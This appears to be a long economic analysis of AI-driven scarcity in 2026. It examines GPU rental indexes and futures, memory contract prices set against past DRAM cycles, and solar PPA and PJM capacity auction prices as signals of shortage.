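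The one-year GPU rental rate rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to growing demand from AI agents, image and video generators, and users of openly available models. Higher memory prices also made servers more expensive, which led some operators to delay new clusters. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Ornn's index shows how much further rents rose. The investor Tunguz gives its B200 figures for the spring and the gap between the B200 and the H200. The forecasting firm FutureSearch gives the June range in *January 2027* (2026), and the Korean journalist 정 (2026) gives the September figures in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The late-November figures come from a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, which SpaceX资讯 (2026) reposted in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.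 The peaks in the table are calculated from the percentage falls in that report.

| Ornn index, 2026 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.03 | $2.31 | – |
| April | $3.15 | $4.95 | – |
| Mid-June | $3.47–3.78 | – | – |
| 7 September | $4.56 | $6.75 | – |
| Peak, mid-October to 11 November | $7.80 | $9.95 | $14.30 |
| Late November | $6.53 | $9.07 | $10.87 |

The rent for a B200 more than quadrupled in eight months. The rent for an H100 on the same index rose 22% in the month to 7 September, to $3.28, although a four-year-old chip would normally get cheaper. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough of the newer chips were turning to the H100.

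Prices from different indexes do not form a consistent series. In early March, Ornn's price for an H200 was $2.03, lower than the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis reported that month for a one-year contract on the older H100. According to EconoTimes's figures, the index that stood at $2.74 in mid-October had been at about $2.62 a month earlier. Ornn's H100 price was $3.28 on 7 September. If that index were Ornn's, H100 rents would have fallen by a fifth in nine days, so the $2.74 probably comes from another index.

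### SpaceX's price cut

The rocket company SpaceX also rents out AI data centres. In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. This brought the price close to what large customers such as Google and the AI developer Anthropic pay for bulk orders. Anthropic had also reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, according to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報). SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Neither company had confirmed the reports.

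Some investors took this as the start of a glut. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SemiAnalysis sees "signs of a broader pricing cooldown" and calls SpaceX the first warning sign. Supply is growing quickly. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. New US limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia may also free chips for American customers. A trading head at Goldman Sachs considered oversupply the biggest medium-term risk, ahead of power and permits.

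Musk disputed this reading on 28 November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports his claim that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters, which developers need to train large models, were getting significantly more expensive. As a result, he said, SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising.

Musk's claim is compatible with the reported cut. If a fifth of a company's GPUs are in small clusters, where the rent falls from $15.25 to $11, and the rest are in large ones, where it rises from $11 to $13, the average rent rises from $11.85 to $12.60. But Musk sells computing power and had a clear interest in denying a glut, as did the executives at Dell and the neocloud CoreWeave who insisted that demand was still outrunning supply. SemiAnalysis did not think the market had peaked either, and expected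 new Blackwell projects to remain profitable.

The price cut for small clusters is weak evidence of a glut, because it removed only the premium that small customers had paid over large ones. The $5 H200 offer is better evidence, because it is a bulk price for later delivery and is 23% below Ornn's current price. But part of that gap may be an ordinary bulk discount, and $5 is still above the H200's price on 7 September.

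### Futures and other forward prices

A futures market would show what many traders expect, rather than what one GPU rental company expects. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) announced futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes, to start trading on 5 October. Each contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and buyers could choose any of the next 36 months. The contracts would settle in cash rather than computing time.

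The contracts missed that date. In September, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, would not approve them in time. The commission extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). No approval or first trade appears to have followed. Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn had announced rival futures in May (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Two more exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking permission to list theirs on 18 November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

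Similar bets already exist elsewhere. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive complained about the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar. One Kalshi contract depends on the average of Ornn's H200 index in January 2027. In June, when an H200 cost about $3.60 an hour, FutureSearch considered competition from newer chips the main force pushing that average down. By 11 November the H200 cost more than twice as much. Helix's *NVIDIA H100 Hourly Perp (H100)* describes a perpetual contract on H100 rent. A perpetual has no end date, so its price is not a forecast for any particular month.

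Reserved rates, which require a longer commitment from the customer, are a rough substitute for futures prices. In early November, Sarı's median reserved price for a B300 was $5.02 an hour, 46% below the on-demand median of $9.32. For the H100, the reserved median was $3.26, 17% below the on-demand median of $3.92. One explanation is that providers expected the shortage of the newest chips to ease and accepted less in exchange for certainty. But the reserved and on-demand prices came from different groups of providers, and the reserved prices covered commitments of different lengths.

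Even if CME's futures start trading, they will be harder to interpret than oil futures. Oil delivered in 2029 will be the same product as oil today, but the H100 will be seven years old by then. A low price for H100 time in 2029 could therefore mean that traders expect the shortage to end, or it could reflect only the chip's age.

### How much of the rent comes from shortage

A rent can rise because chips are scarce or because they cost more to buy. To separate the two, an analyst has to estimate replacement cost, the rent that would just pay for a new machine. For each hour that a customer rents the chip, the equipment has to earn:

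equipment cost per hour = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) ÷ (8,760 × share of hours rented)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require, n is the number of years the chip earns money, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

Suppose the equipment for one H100 costs $36,000. This is plausible, since Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives median asking prices of $30,750 per GPU for refurbished H100 servers and $40,555 for new ones. If investors want the money back over five years with a 10% return, and customers rent the chip 80% of the time, the equipment has to earn about $1.36 an hour. Electricity and other running costs bring the total to $1.81, which leaves about $0.54 of March's $2.35 rent.

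At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, nobody would have bought a new H100 on these terms, because the owner would have lost $0.11 an hour. Existing owners would still have kept theirs running, because each hour cost them only $0.45.

The surplus of $0.54 depends heavily on how long the chip keeps earning.

| Assumption | Rent needed in the first year | Left over at $2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of steady earnings | $1.81 | $0.54 |
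| Three years of steady earnings | $2.52 | −$0.17 |
| Five years, with earnings falling by a fifth each year | $2.38 | −$0.03 |

The last row resembles the period from early 2023 to October 2025, when one-year H100 rents fell by about a fifth a year. An investor who expected rents to fall that fast again would not have considered March's rent unusually high. The surplus also shrinks if equipment costs more. At $46,000 instead of $36,000, the required rent in the first row rises to $2.18, leaving a surplus of only $0.17.

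For the newest chips, the result hardly depends on these assumptions. Hashrate Index's median asking price for a B300 server was $68,035 per GPU, which comes to $2.56 an hour on the original terms. Adding $1 an hour for running costs brings the rent an owner would need to $3.56. Ornn's price was still $10.87 after the November fall, so the fall removed only part of a very large surplus. At that rent, a B300 would pay for itself in about a year, though a large cluster also needs networking between the servers.

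### Why it is not Hotelling's rent

At $2.35 an hour, the H100 in the example earns a quasi-rent of $1.90 an hour, which is its income above running cost. Of this, $1.36 covers the cost of the machine, and customers pay the other $0.54 because there are too few machines. New factories and data centres can eliminate that $0.54, whereas investment could not eliminate the rent on a fixed stock of ore.

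Hotelling's mine owner can leave a tonne in the ground and sell it next year, but a GPU owner cannot save an idle hour of computing time to sell in a future shortage. GPU rent therefore does not have to rise at the rate of interest. It can fall by a quarter in six weeks, as the B300's did, even if every owner expects the fall.

Customers can partly make up for the lack of storage by signing a contract early and keeping it. In early 2026, customers who had on-demand machines refused to give them up, and some sublet part of their clusters. An expected shortage can therefore raise today's rent, but only by leading some customers to hold machines that others would have rented.

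### Rent per chip and the cost of AI

People rent GPUs to get a trained model or an answer, and the cost of either depends partly on how much work the chip does in an hour. On 7 September, Ornn's hourly rents were $6.75 for a B200 and $3.28 for an H100. If the B200 did three times as much work per hour (an invented ratio), a job that took an hour on the H100 would cost $3.28 there and $2.25 on the B200. Switching to the B200 would cut the cost of the job by almost a third, even though the hourly rent is about twice as high.

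Better software and smaller models have the same effect. Ornn also tracks what customers pay for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. From late August to late November, B200 rents rose 48%, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. For rent to stay the same share of token revenue, each GPU-hour would have had to produce about 2.9 times as many tokens.

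Efficiency probably did not improve that much in three months. Ornn weights each model by how many tokens customers buy, so its average price falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes. The average also falls when they reuse stored text at a discount. Anthropic may have accepted a lower margin, and it got some of its computing under contracts signed before rents rose.

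One advantage of using the H100 rather than newer chips to measure scarcity is that it stays the same from year to year, so if its rental price rises as it ages, better quality cannot be the reason. But such a rise does not mean that AI itself is getting more expensive.

### AI output during the shortage

Rents rose with the shortage, as lithium prices did in 2020, so they provided almost no advance warning. In December 2025, the one-year H100 rent was still within 2% of its October low. It passed $2 in late January, and customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February. A renter who watched the index had a few weeks' notice at best, far less time than it takes to build a data centre.

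AI output did not stall either. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later, as chips sold out. Companies kept releasing new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By late November, 自由時報 was reporting on physics research done with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also reported that Claude, in further work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, had cut 17 million lines of proof code to 76,000.

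Tunguz noticed that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rents, which suggests that rents rose because AI was selling well. Releases are now so frequent that most jumps would fall near one by chance, but chip shipments also support this explanation. If JPMorgan's estimate is right, they grew by 61% in 2026, so rents rose because demand grew even faster than supply.

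Many customers still could not rent all the GPUs they wanted. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. The largest AI developers were in a better position because they sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of tens of thousands of chips. They were also renewing their older contracts, and smaller companies had to compete for the remaining chips.

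This division makes the rents that indexes measure very volatile. If the large developers hold 80 of every 100 chips and take four more, everyone else's supply drops from 20 to 16, or by a fifth. If a 10% higher price makes these other customers use about 5% less, their rent has to rise by 56%. That rise would look like a sign of a growing shortage of computing power for AI, even though the largest developers would have more than before. Rents can fall just as steeply if a developer returns 50,000 chips, as Anthropic reportedly plans to do.

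Rents also moved differently from business spending on AI in the second half of the year. The payments company Ramp tracks what tens of thousands of American companies pay OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX资讯 reports that their spending on tokens rose by 42% in July, then by 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October, while B200 rents kept climbing until 8 November. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12% higher than a month earlier, but rents had started to fall. Ramp's figures cover only part of the demand for chips, because developers also use them to train new models, which doesn't show up in customers' bills.

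## Memory prices

GPU rents rose in 2026 partly because higher memory prices had made servers more expensive. Records of memory prices go back much further than those of GPU rents and cover several complete booms and busts, so an observer can compare the current rise with earlier ones.

### Three products and two prices

A computer keeps the data it is working on in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge and loses the data when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked next to an AI processor so that data can move between them faster. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM. NAND flash keeps data without power and is the main component of solid-state drives (SSDs).

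Three companies sell most of the world's DRAM. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce estimates that Samsung had 37.8% of the revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6% (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). China's CXMT, the fourth-largest producer, had 8% early in the year, according to ICT Business' *DRAM revenue surges to almost 100 billion in 1Q26*.

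Most memory buyers negotiate a contract price with a manufacturer. DRAMeXchange, a division of TrendForce, surveys both buyers and manufacturers. Individual prices are confidential, so it publishes only the highest, lowest and average, as DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* explains. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* adds that the survey leaves out special deals with strategic customers, who may be the most important buyers for AI. Only 5% to 10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market, where brokers and companies that assemble chips into memory modules trade every day.

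Such a small market can give false signals. In July 2019, Japan tightened its controls on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea, and spot prices rose by 24%. But hardly anyone traded at those prices, and manufacturers still held three to five months of unsold stock. The contract price of a standard module fell by 10.5% that month, according to TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019).

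### The rise of 2025 and 2026

TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%* (2025) reports that contract prices for most kinds of DRAM began to rise in the second quarter of 2025. The table gives TrendForce's figures for quarter-to-quarter changes. The DRAM figures in the first two rows are outcomes, and the other price figures are forecasts or estimates.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM price | NAND flash price | DRAM revenue |
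|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | +45–50% | – | $54 billion |
| First, 2026 | +93–98% | +55–60% | $97 billion |
| Second, 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% | $155 billion |
| Third, 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% | $193 billion |
| Fourth, 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% | – |

Together, these figures imply that conventional DRAM cost more than five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives larger increases, of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, which TrendForce took from press reports. These increases are hard to reconcile with total DRAM revenue, which grew by 60% and then 24.5%.

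Almost all of the growth in DRAM revenue came from higher prices. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that third-quarter revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while bits shipped rose only about 4% in the quarter (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*).

Forecasters who talk to buyers and sellers every month underestimated the rise. TrendForce first expected an increase of 8–13% for the last quarter of 2025, then raised its forecast to 18–23% in late October (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025)). I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* put the actual increase at more than twice the revised forecast. TrendForce also raised its forecast for the next quarter, from 55–60% to 90–95% (*Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026)).

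HBM is the kind of memory most closely tied to AI, yet its contract prices fell in early 2026 while conventional DRAM prices nearly doubled, according to DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). HBM prices alone would not have shown the shortage, probably because buyers had agreed on them for the year before it became severe. By June, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to rise severalfold in 2027 (*Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, reposted by NewMaxx, 2026).

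AI also raised demand for conventional DRAM, which made it scarce. Cloud companies were installing more general-purpose servers to run AI agents, and these servers use ordinary memory modules.

TrendForce expects the rise to end in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports its forecast that DRAM prices will rise 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. A week later, TrendForce said prices might be flat in the second half. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects NAND prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter and to keep falling after that. These forecasts may be no better than the earlier ones. On 6 November, TrendForce still expected DRAM price increases to gain momentum in early 2027.

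### Earlier booms and busts

Memory shortages have alarmed buyers before. Ernie (2016), in the newsletter Tedium, recalls that the Chicago Tribune compared the DRAM shortage of 1988 to the oil shortages of the 1970s. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Memory Mania*, describe most of the booms since then and find that they usually turned into busts within one or two years.

| Boom | Main new demand | Length of the rise | What followed |
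|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | Windows PCs | About two years | Prices fell by more than 60% |
| 2009–10 | Smartphones and cloud servers | About a year | A standard contract price fell 46% by November 2010 |
| 2016–18 | Cloud servers | About two years | Prices fell from late 2018 and were still falling in July 2019 |
| 2021 | Purchases during the pandemic | Three quarters | Prices were still falling in early 2023, by 20% in one quarter |
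| 2025–26 | AI | Seven quarters so far | – |

The current rise in memory prices is larger than the last big one, which peaked in 2018. Counterpoint put the average price at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $1 for server memory at the 2018 peak, although the two figures cover different mixes of products.

Memory prices can fall faster in a bust than they rise in a boom. After the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, DRAM prices fell at a rate of 40% a quarter through December. Hutcheson's *The DRAM crash of 2008* notes that this rate would have cut prices by 87% over a year.

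Better technology used to offset price increases quickly. Patel and colleagues report that the number of bits on a chip of a given size grew about a hundredfold per decade when the industry was progressing fastest, but only about doubled over the past decade. If the cost of making a chip stays the same, the old pace cuts the cost of a bit by 37% a year and the recent pace by 7%. Cheaper production would therefore offset a doubling of the price in 18 months at the old pace, but would take ten years at the recent one.

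This slowdown in density growth is the best evidence for a lasting limit in memory, and it makes buyers depend more on new factories. But density has been growing slowly for a long time, so the slowdown explains little of a fivefold price increase within a year.

### Telling a boom from a lasting limit

A lasting limit should raise the cost of production, while a shortage of factories mainly raises existing owners' profits. In mid-2026, Micron told investors to expect a gross margin of about 86% for the next quarter, which means its chips would sell for about seven times what they cost to make. Micron still has to pay for research and earn a return on its factories out of that margin, but much of it is quasi-rent, like the extra income of GPU owners, and it gives producers a strong reason to expand.

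Construction plans are a second clue. In 1995 and 1996, companies announced about 50 new chip factories, and in March 1995 the research firm Dataquest already asked whether PCs could absorb the planned DRAM capacity (*1995-1996 DRAM Fab Outlook* (1995)). In 2017, during the cloud-server boom, IC Insights predicted that Samsung and Micron would expand to protect their market shares and prices would then fall (report reposted on SemiWiki). Hutcheson (2010), in *DRAM Bubbles*, advised watching for equipment orders and expansion plans that outgrow the market. He thought this sign was visible in 2006, when chipmakers were putting up factory buildings that could not produce anything for at least two years.

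Inventories and delivery times help show when the market turned. Dataquest's report titles from early 1996 describe shorter delivery times and rising inventories as the Windows boom ended. Orders are less reliable, because worried buyers order more than they need. During the pandemic, many buyers placed the same order with two or three suppliers, which made demand look larger than it was.

None of these clues is reliable on its own. In January 2007, an analyst at the research firm Gartner forecast that DRAM revenue would grow by 16% that year and 4% the next. Revenue fell in both years. A decade or so earlier, after the Windows boom had ended, Tech Monitor reported forecasts of higher prices and a possible serious shortage of newer chips in late 1997 and 1998. Instead, the price per bit fell by at least half in each of those years, during the Asian financial crisis.

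In late 2026, the evidence suggests that the memory boom will take some time to end. Producers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. New factory space takes years to build, so the three largest producers are adding supply mainly by switching to denser chips. Samsung's newest process yields about 70% more bits from each silicon wafer than its process from two generations earlier. CXMT is raising money to expand, and Chinese producers expect to have most of their planned new capacity within two years. Producers have both the motive and the means to make more memory, but it is unclear whether demand from AI will grow even faster.

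### When producers hold back supply

With so few producers, prices can rise because the producers have agreed to raise them. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million. In 2010, the European Commission fined memory producers a total of €331 million for a cartel that ran from 1998 to 2002. Price increases in those years are therefore poor evidence of a shortage.

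Producers can also raise the price without a secret agreement if each decides to produce less. In 2009, DRAM makers cut production by 23%, and the price per bit rose by 77% between January and December, even though sales for the year fell by 6%. Hutcheson thought this was probably the first time that DRAM makers had returned to profit during a decline in sales without colluding. The industry was using only 79% of its capacity, compared with 98% in 2006, so producers were holding back supply. Someone who looked only at prices would have inferred a serious shortage.

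The low stocks in 2026 suggest that producers were not hoarding finished chips. But early in the year they shifted some of the shortage from DRAM to NAND by converting some NAND production lines to the more profitable DRAM, so part of the rise in NAND prices was a side effect of the DRAM shortage.

### Slower price growth in a worse shortage

Sellers can allocate chips among customers instead of selling to the highest bidder. In early 2026 they did so based on how much they thought each customer really needed and on keeping a balance between important accounts. A buyer who receives half of an order may be willing to pay far more than the recorded price for the other half.

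*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in late October that price growth had slowed sharply while shortages were getting worse. Industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters, but TrendForce expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts can be right if Han's sources were describing the supply left for smaller buyers, such as module makers, after the manufacturers serve customers with long-term agreements.

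Those agreements also help explain the slower price growth, because their price ceilings cover nearly half of the memory that customers buy. Suppose the price of memory outside the agreements rises by 20% in each of two quarters, and only in the second do ceilings limit the increase to 5% for half of all purchases. The average increase then slows from 20% to 12.5%, even though memory production hasn't grown. To detect a worsening shortage under these conditions, an analyst needs to know what share of customers' orders suppliers fill.

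The other reason for slower growth is that phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could pay. Buyers at that limit buy less, which normally relieves a shortage. But *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that memory for phones remained in short supply even as phone production shrank, because memory makers kept moving capacity to servers.

### Who gave up memory to AI

Makers of consumer electronics were the first buyers to lose out. In January 2026, DRAMeXchange's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* described American cloud companies locking in supply and forcing other buyers to accept higher prices. In the second quarter, memory manufacturers reduced shipments to PC makers, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*. By the third quarter, shipments of phones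 and PCs had fallen by about 20%. Samsung's own mobile and network division lost money in a quarter when the company as a whole made a record profit of about $80 billion.

Consumers also got less memory in each device. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that PC brands put smaller SSDs in their mainstream models. It also cites TrendForce's projection that demand for data-centre SSDs, measured in bits, will grow by more than 80% in 2026.

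An example with invented shares shows how much AI can gain from such a transfer. Suppose AI and consumer devices each use 50 of every 100 units of memory. Total supply then grows by 4%, to 104, while consumer use falls by 20%, to 40. That leaves 64 units for AI, 28% more than before. The price rises steeply because consumers are reluctant to use less memory, but AI continues to grow.

The transfer cannot continue for long. If AI's use keeps growing by 28% a year and supply by 4%, consumer devices will have about 26 units left after the second year and 8 after the third. In the fourth year, AI would need more than the entire supply, though new factories would postpone this limit. To judge how close AI is to the limit, analysts should therefore track how much memory other buyers still use, as well as the price.

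Memory prices could slow AI sooner by using up cloud companies' budgets. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending would grow by 98% and then 50%. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory. Memory spending would therefore rise by more than total spending in 2027, and the amount left for processors, buildings and everything else would fall from $105 to $95.

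The estimate for 2027 now looks too high. In November, TrendForce lowered its revenue forecasts, which now imply that spending on DRAM and NAND by all buyers will grow by about 56% in 2027. If cloud companies' spending on memory grew at that rate, instead of more than doubling, memory would take up about 49% of their budgets.

Some cloud companies had already begun to order less server memory and fewer SSDs in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). TrendForce expects other cloud companies to quickly buy the DRAM they gave up, but not all of the NAND. The companies that cut their orders may have reached the limit of their budgets or ordered more than they needed, and the contract price would look the same in either case.

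## Electricity contracts and capacity auctions

Electricity costs cloud companies far less than memory does, but a data centre without enough electricity cannot run its chips. Two kinds of price might reveal a power shortage. One is the price in a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a power plant's electricity. The other is the capacity price, which plants receive for being available when demand peaks, in addition to what they earn from selling electricity.

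### What goes into a PPA price

Someone who wants to build a solar farm needs a price per megawatt-hour (MWh) that covers the cost of building and running it:

lowest acceptable price = (building cost after tax credits × yearly recovery share + yearly running cost) ÷ MWh sold per year

The recovery share is the fraction of the building cost that a solar farm has to earn back each year to give investors their return. Suppose a farm costs $1.6 million per megawatt (MW) to build and $25,000 per MW a year to run, and a tax credit covers 30% of the building cost. Each MW produces 2,190 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, a quarter of what it would produce at full output all year. If investors want 8% a year over 25 years, the recovery share is 9.4% and the developer needs about $59 per MWh.

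| Change in the example | Price needed per MWh |
|---|---|
| None | $59 |
| Investors want 9% instead of 8% | $63 |
| Tariffs raise the building cost by 10% | $64 |
| The tax credit disappears | $80 |

Demand for electricity is the same in every row. It affects the price through buyers, who compare the offer with what power will probably cost on the wholesale market and may pay extra for clean power or a fixed price. When there are many buyers, developers can charge more than their minimum.

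### Cheaper solar while data centres were buying

LevelTen Energy, a marketplace for these contracts, publishes an index of the prices that developers offer, which may differ from the prices in signed contracts. North American solar prices rose by about 5% in the third quarter of 2026, to $64.23 per MWh, and LevelTen mainly blamed new tariffs (Penrod, 2026, *Solar PPA prices jump 5% in Q3, mainly on new trade tariffs*). A year earlier, it had also mainly blamed tariffs, which then affected steel, aluminium and copper (TaiyangNews, *North American PPA Prices Rise, Europe Sees Dip In Q3 2025*).

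The second quarter of 2026 is more useful for judging the effect of AI. LevelTen Energy's *LevelTen North American PPA Price Index, Q2 2026* (2026) describes data centre companies buying "at scale", yet solar prices fell by 4.8%. More than half of the fall came from California. LevelTen thinks the rest was probably due to high prices and pending changes to emissions reporting rules, which put off other corporate buyers. GPU rents rose steeply in the same months.

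Wind prices rose by 13.8% in the year to the third quarter, mostly because of a permitting problem unrelated to AI. Since August 2025, the US Department of Defense has almost stopped issuing the agreements that new wind projects need, so buyers pay a premium for projects that already have all their permits. In Europe, solar prices fell from just under €80 per MWh at the end of 2022 to €57.44 three years later. LevelTen attributed the fall to demand for renewable power lagging behind supply, according to PV Tech's *North American solar PPA prices climb to US$61.67/MWh*.

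Solar prices are also a poor guide to the supply of dependable power, because data centres run at night, when solar panels generate nothing. Nuclear and gas plants can supply them around the clock, but the companies seldom publish their prices. In 2024, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Microsoft would pay about $110 to $115 per MWh for power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner, Constellation, had agreed to restart. If that outside estimate is right, power from this one plant would cost roughly 75% more than solar did in late 2026. Gas contracts are harder to compare because many pass the cost of fuel on to the buyer and so have no fixed total price.

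### PJM's auctions

PJM operates the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It buys capacity at auction, normally about three years ahead. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, but data centres and other customers do not bid. Instead, PJM draws the demand curve, based on its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve large enough to limit shortages to one day in ten years. When offers fall short of that total, the price moves up the curve.

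After the price rose sharply in 2024, PJM agreed with state governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to put a cap and a floor on the price in four auctions. The table combines figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) with the December 2025 results from PJM (2025). Prices are per megawatt per day, and each delivery year starts in June.

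| Delivery year | Clearing price | PJM's estimate without the cap | Shortfall | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | None | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | None | – |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | None (139 MW to spare) | 2,669 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 6,623 MW | 774 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 6,831 MW | 525 MW |

Before the cap, the price seems to have indicated scarcity correctly. It rose more than ninefold in the mid-2024 auction, while reserves were still above target. The first auction to fall short of the target came about a year and a half later, for a delivery year that begins in June 2027. Few of the prices in this history have indicated scarcity that far in advance.

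Part of the jump, however, came from a recent change in how PJM estimates what each plant can deliver at the riskiest times. The new method credited plants with less capacity. In *Full of Cold Air*, published by SemiAnalysis, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If they are right, the high price partly reflected those errors rather than a real shortage of capacity.

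### A price that could not rise

Since then, the price has carried almost no information. The cap was $256.75 per megawatt of installed capacity in all three auctions. PJM divides this cap by the share of a reference plant's capacity that PJM expects to be available when the grid is at greatest risk. For 2028/29 that share was 79%, which gives $325. The small price differences between the capped auctions in the table come entirely from this conversion.

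PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lowers the share to 76% for the December 2026 auction, which raises the cap to $337.83. If that auction also clears at the cap, the recorded price will rise by 4% because of this adjustment rather than a change in supply or demand.

The clearing price did not reflect the growing scarcity over the three capped auctions. It fell by 1%, while PJM's estimate of the uncapped price rose by 43%. New capacity fell by 80%, and a small surplus became a shortfall of 6.8 gigawatts (GW), or about 4% of the target.

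The cap also hid price differences between places. In the 2025/26 auction, before the cap, capacity cost $466 in the Baltimore area and $444 in the Virginia utility Dominion's area, well above the rest of the grid. Under the cap, every area has paid the same price. PJM estimates that without it, northern Illinois would have paid $776.69 for 2028/29, 40% more than everywhere else.

These estimates are not free-market prices either. PJM's demand curve has a maximum price that depends on the cost of building a new plant, and with supply this far below target, the uncapped price was probably at or near that maximum. PJM also reused the offers that sellers had made under the cap, and they might have offered differently without it.

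It is less clear whether the cap caused the shortage. According to PJM's simulation, removing the cap would have added $13.3 billion to the value of the 2028/29 auction but only 77 MW of capacity, because almost every plant on offer had already cleared. The auction took place only 23 months before delivery, too late for most developers to plan and build a plant. But a simulation based on existing offers cannot count plants that nobody proposed because the price was too low. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be viable. PJM accepts in its report that a cap can reduce investment. The cap could therefore make little difference to supply in 2028 but a larger one in the 2030s.

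### Shortages measured in megawatts

With the price capped, the shortage appears in PJM's reserves instead. The reserve margin for 2028/29 is 14.7%, against a target of 20%. PJM stresses that this raises the risk of blackouts but does not necessarily mean they will happen. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study of that risk for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. In the study's worst case for continued data centre growth, the grid would run short on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's limit.

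When power is short, someone also has to decide whose supply to cut. PJM proposed starting with large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of this plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

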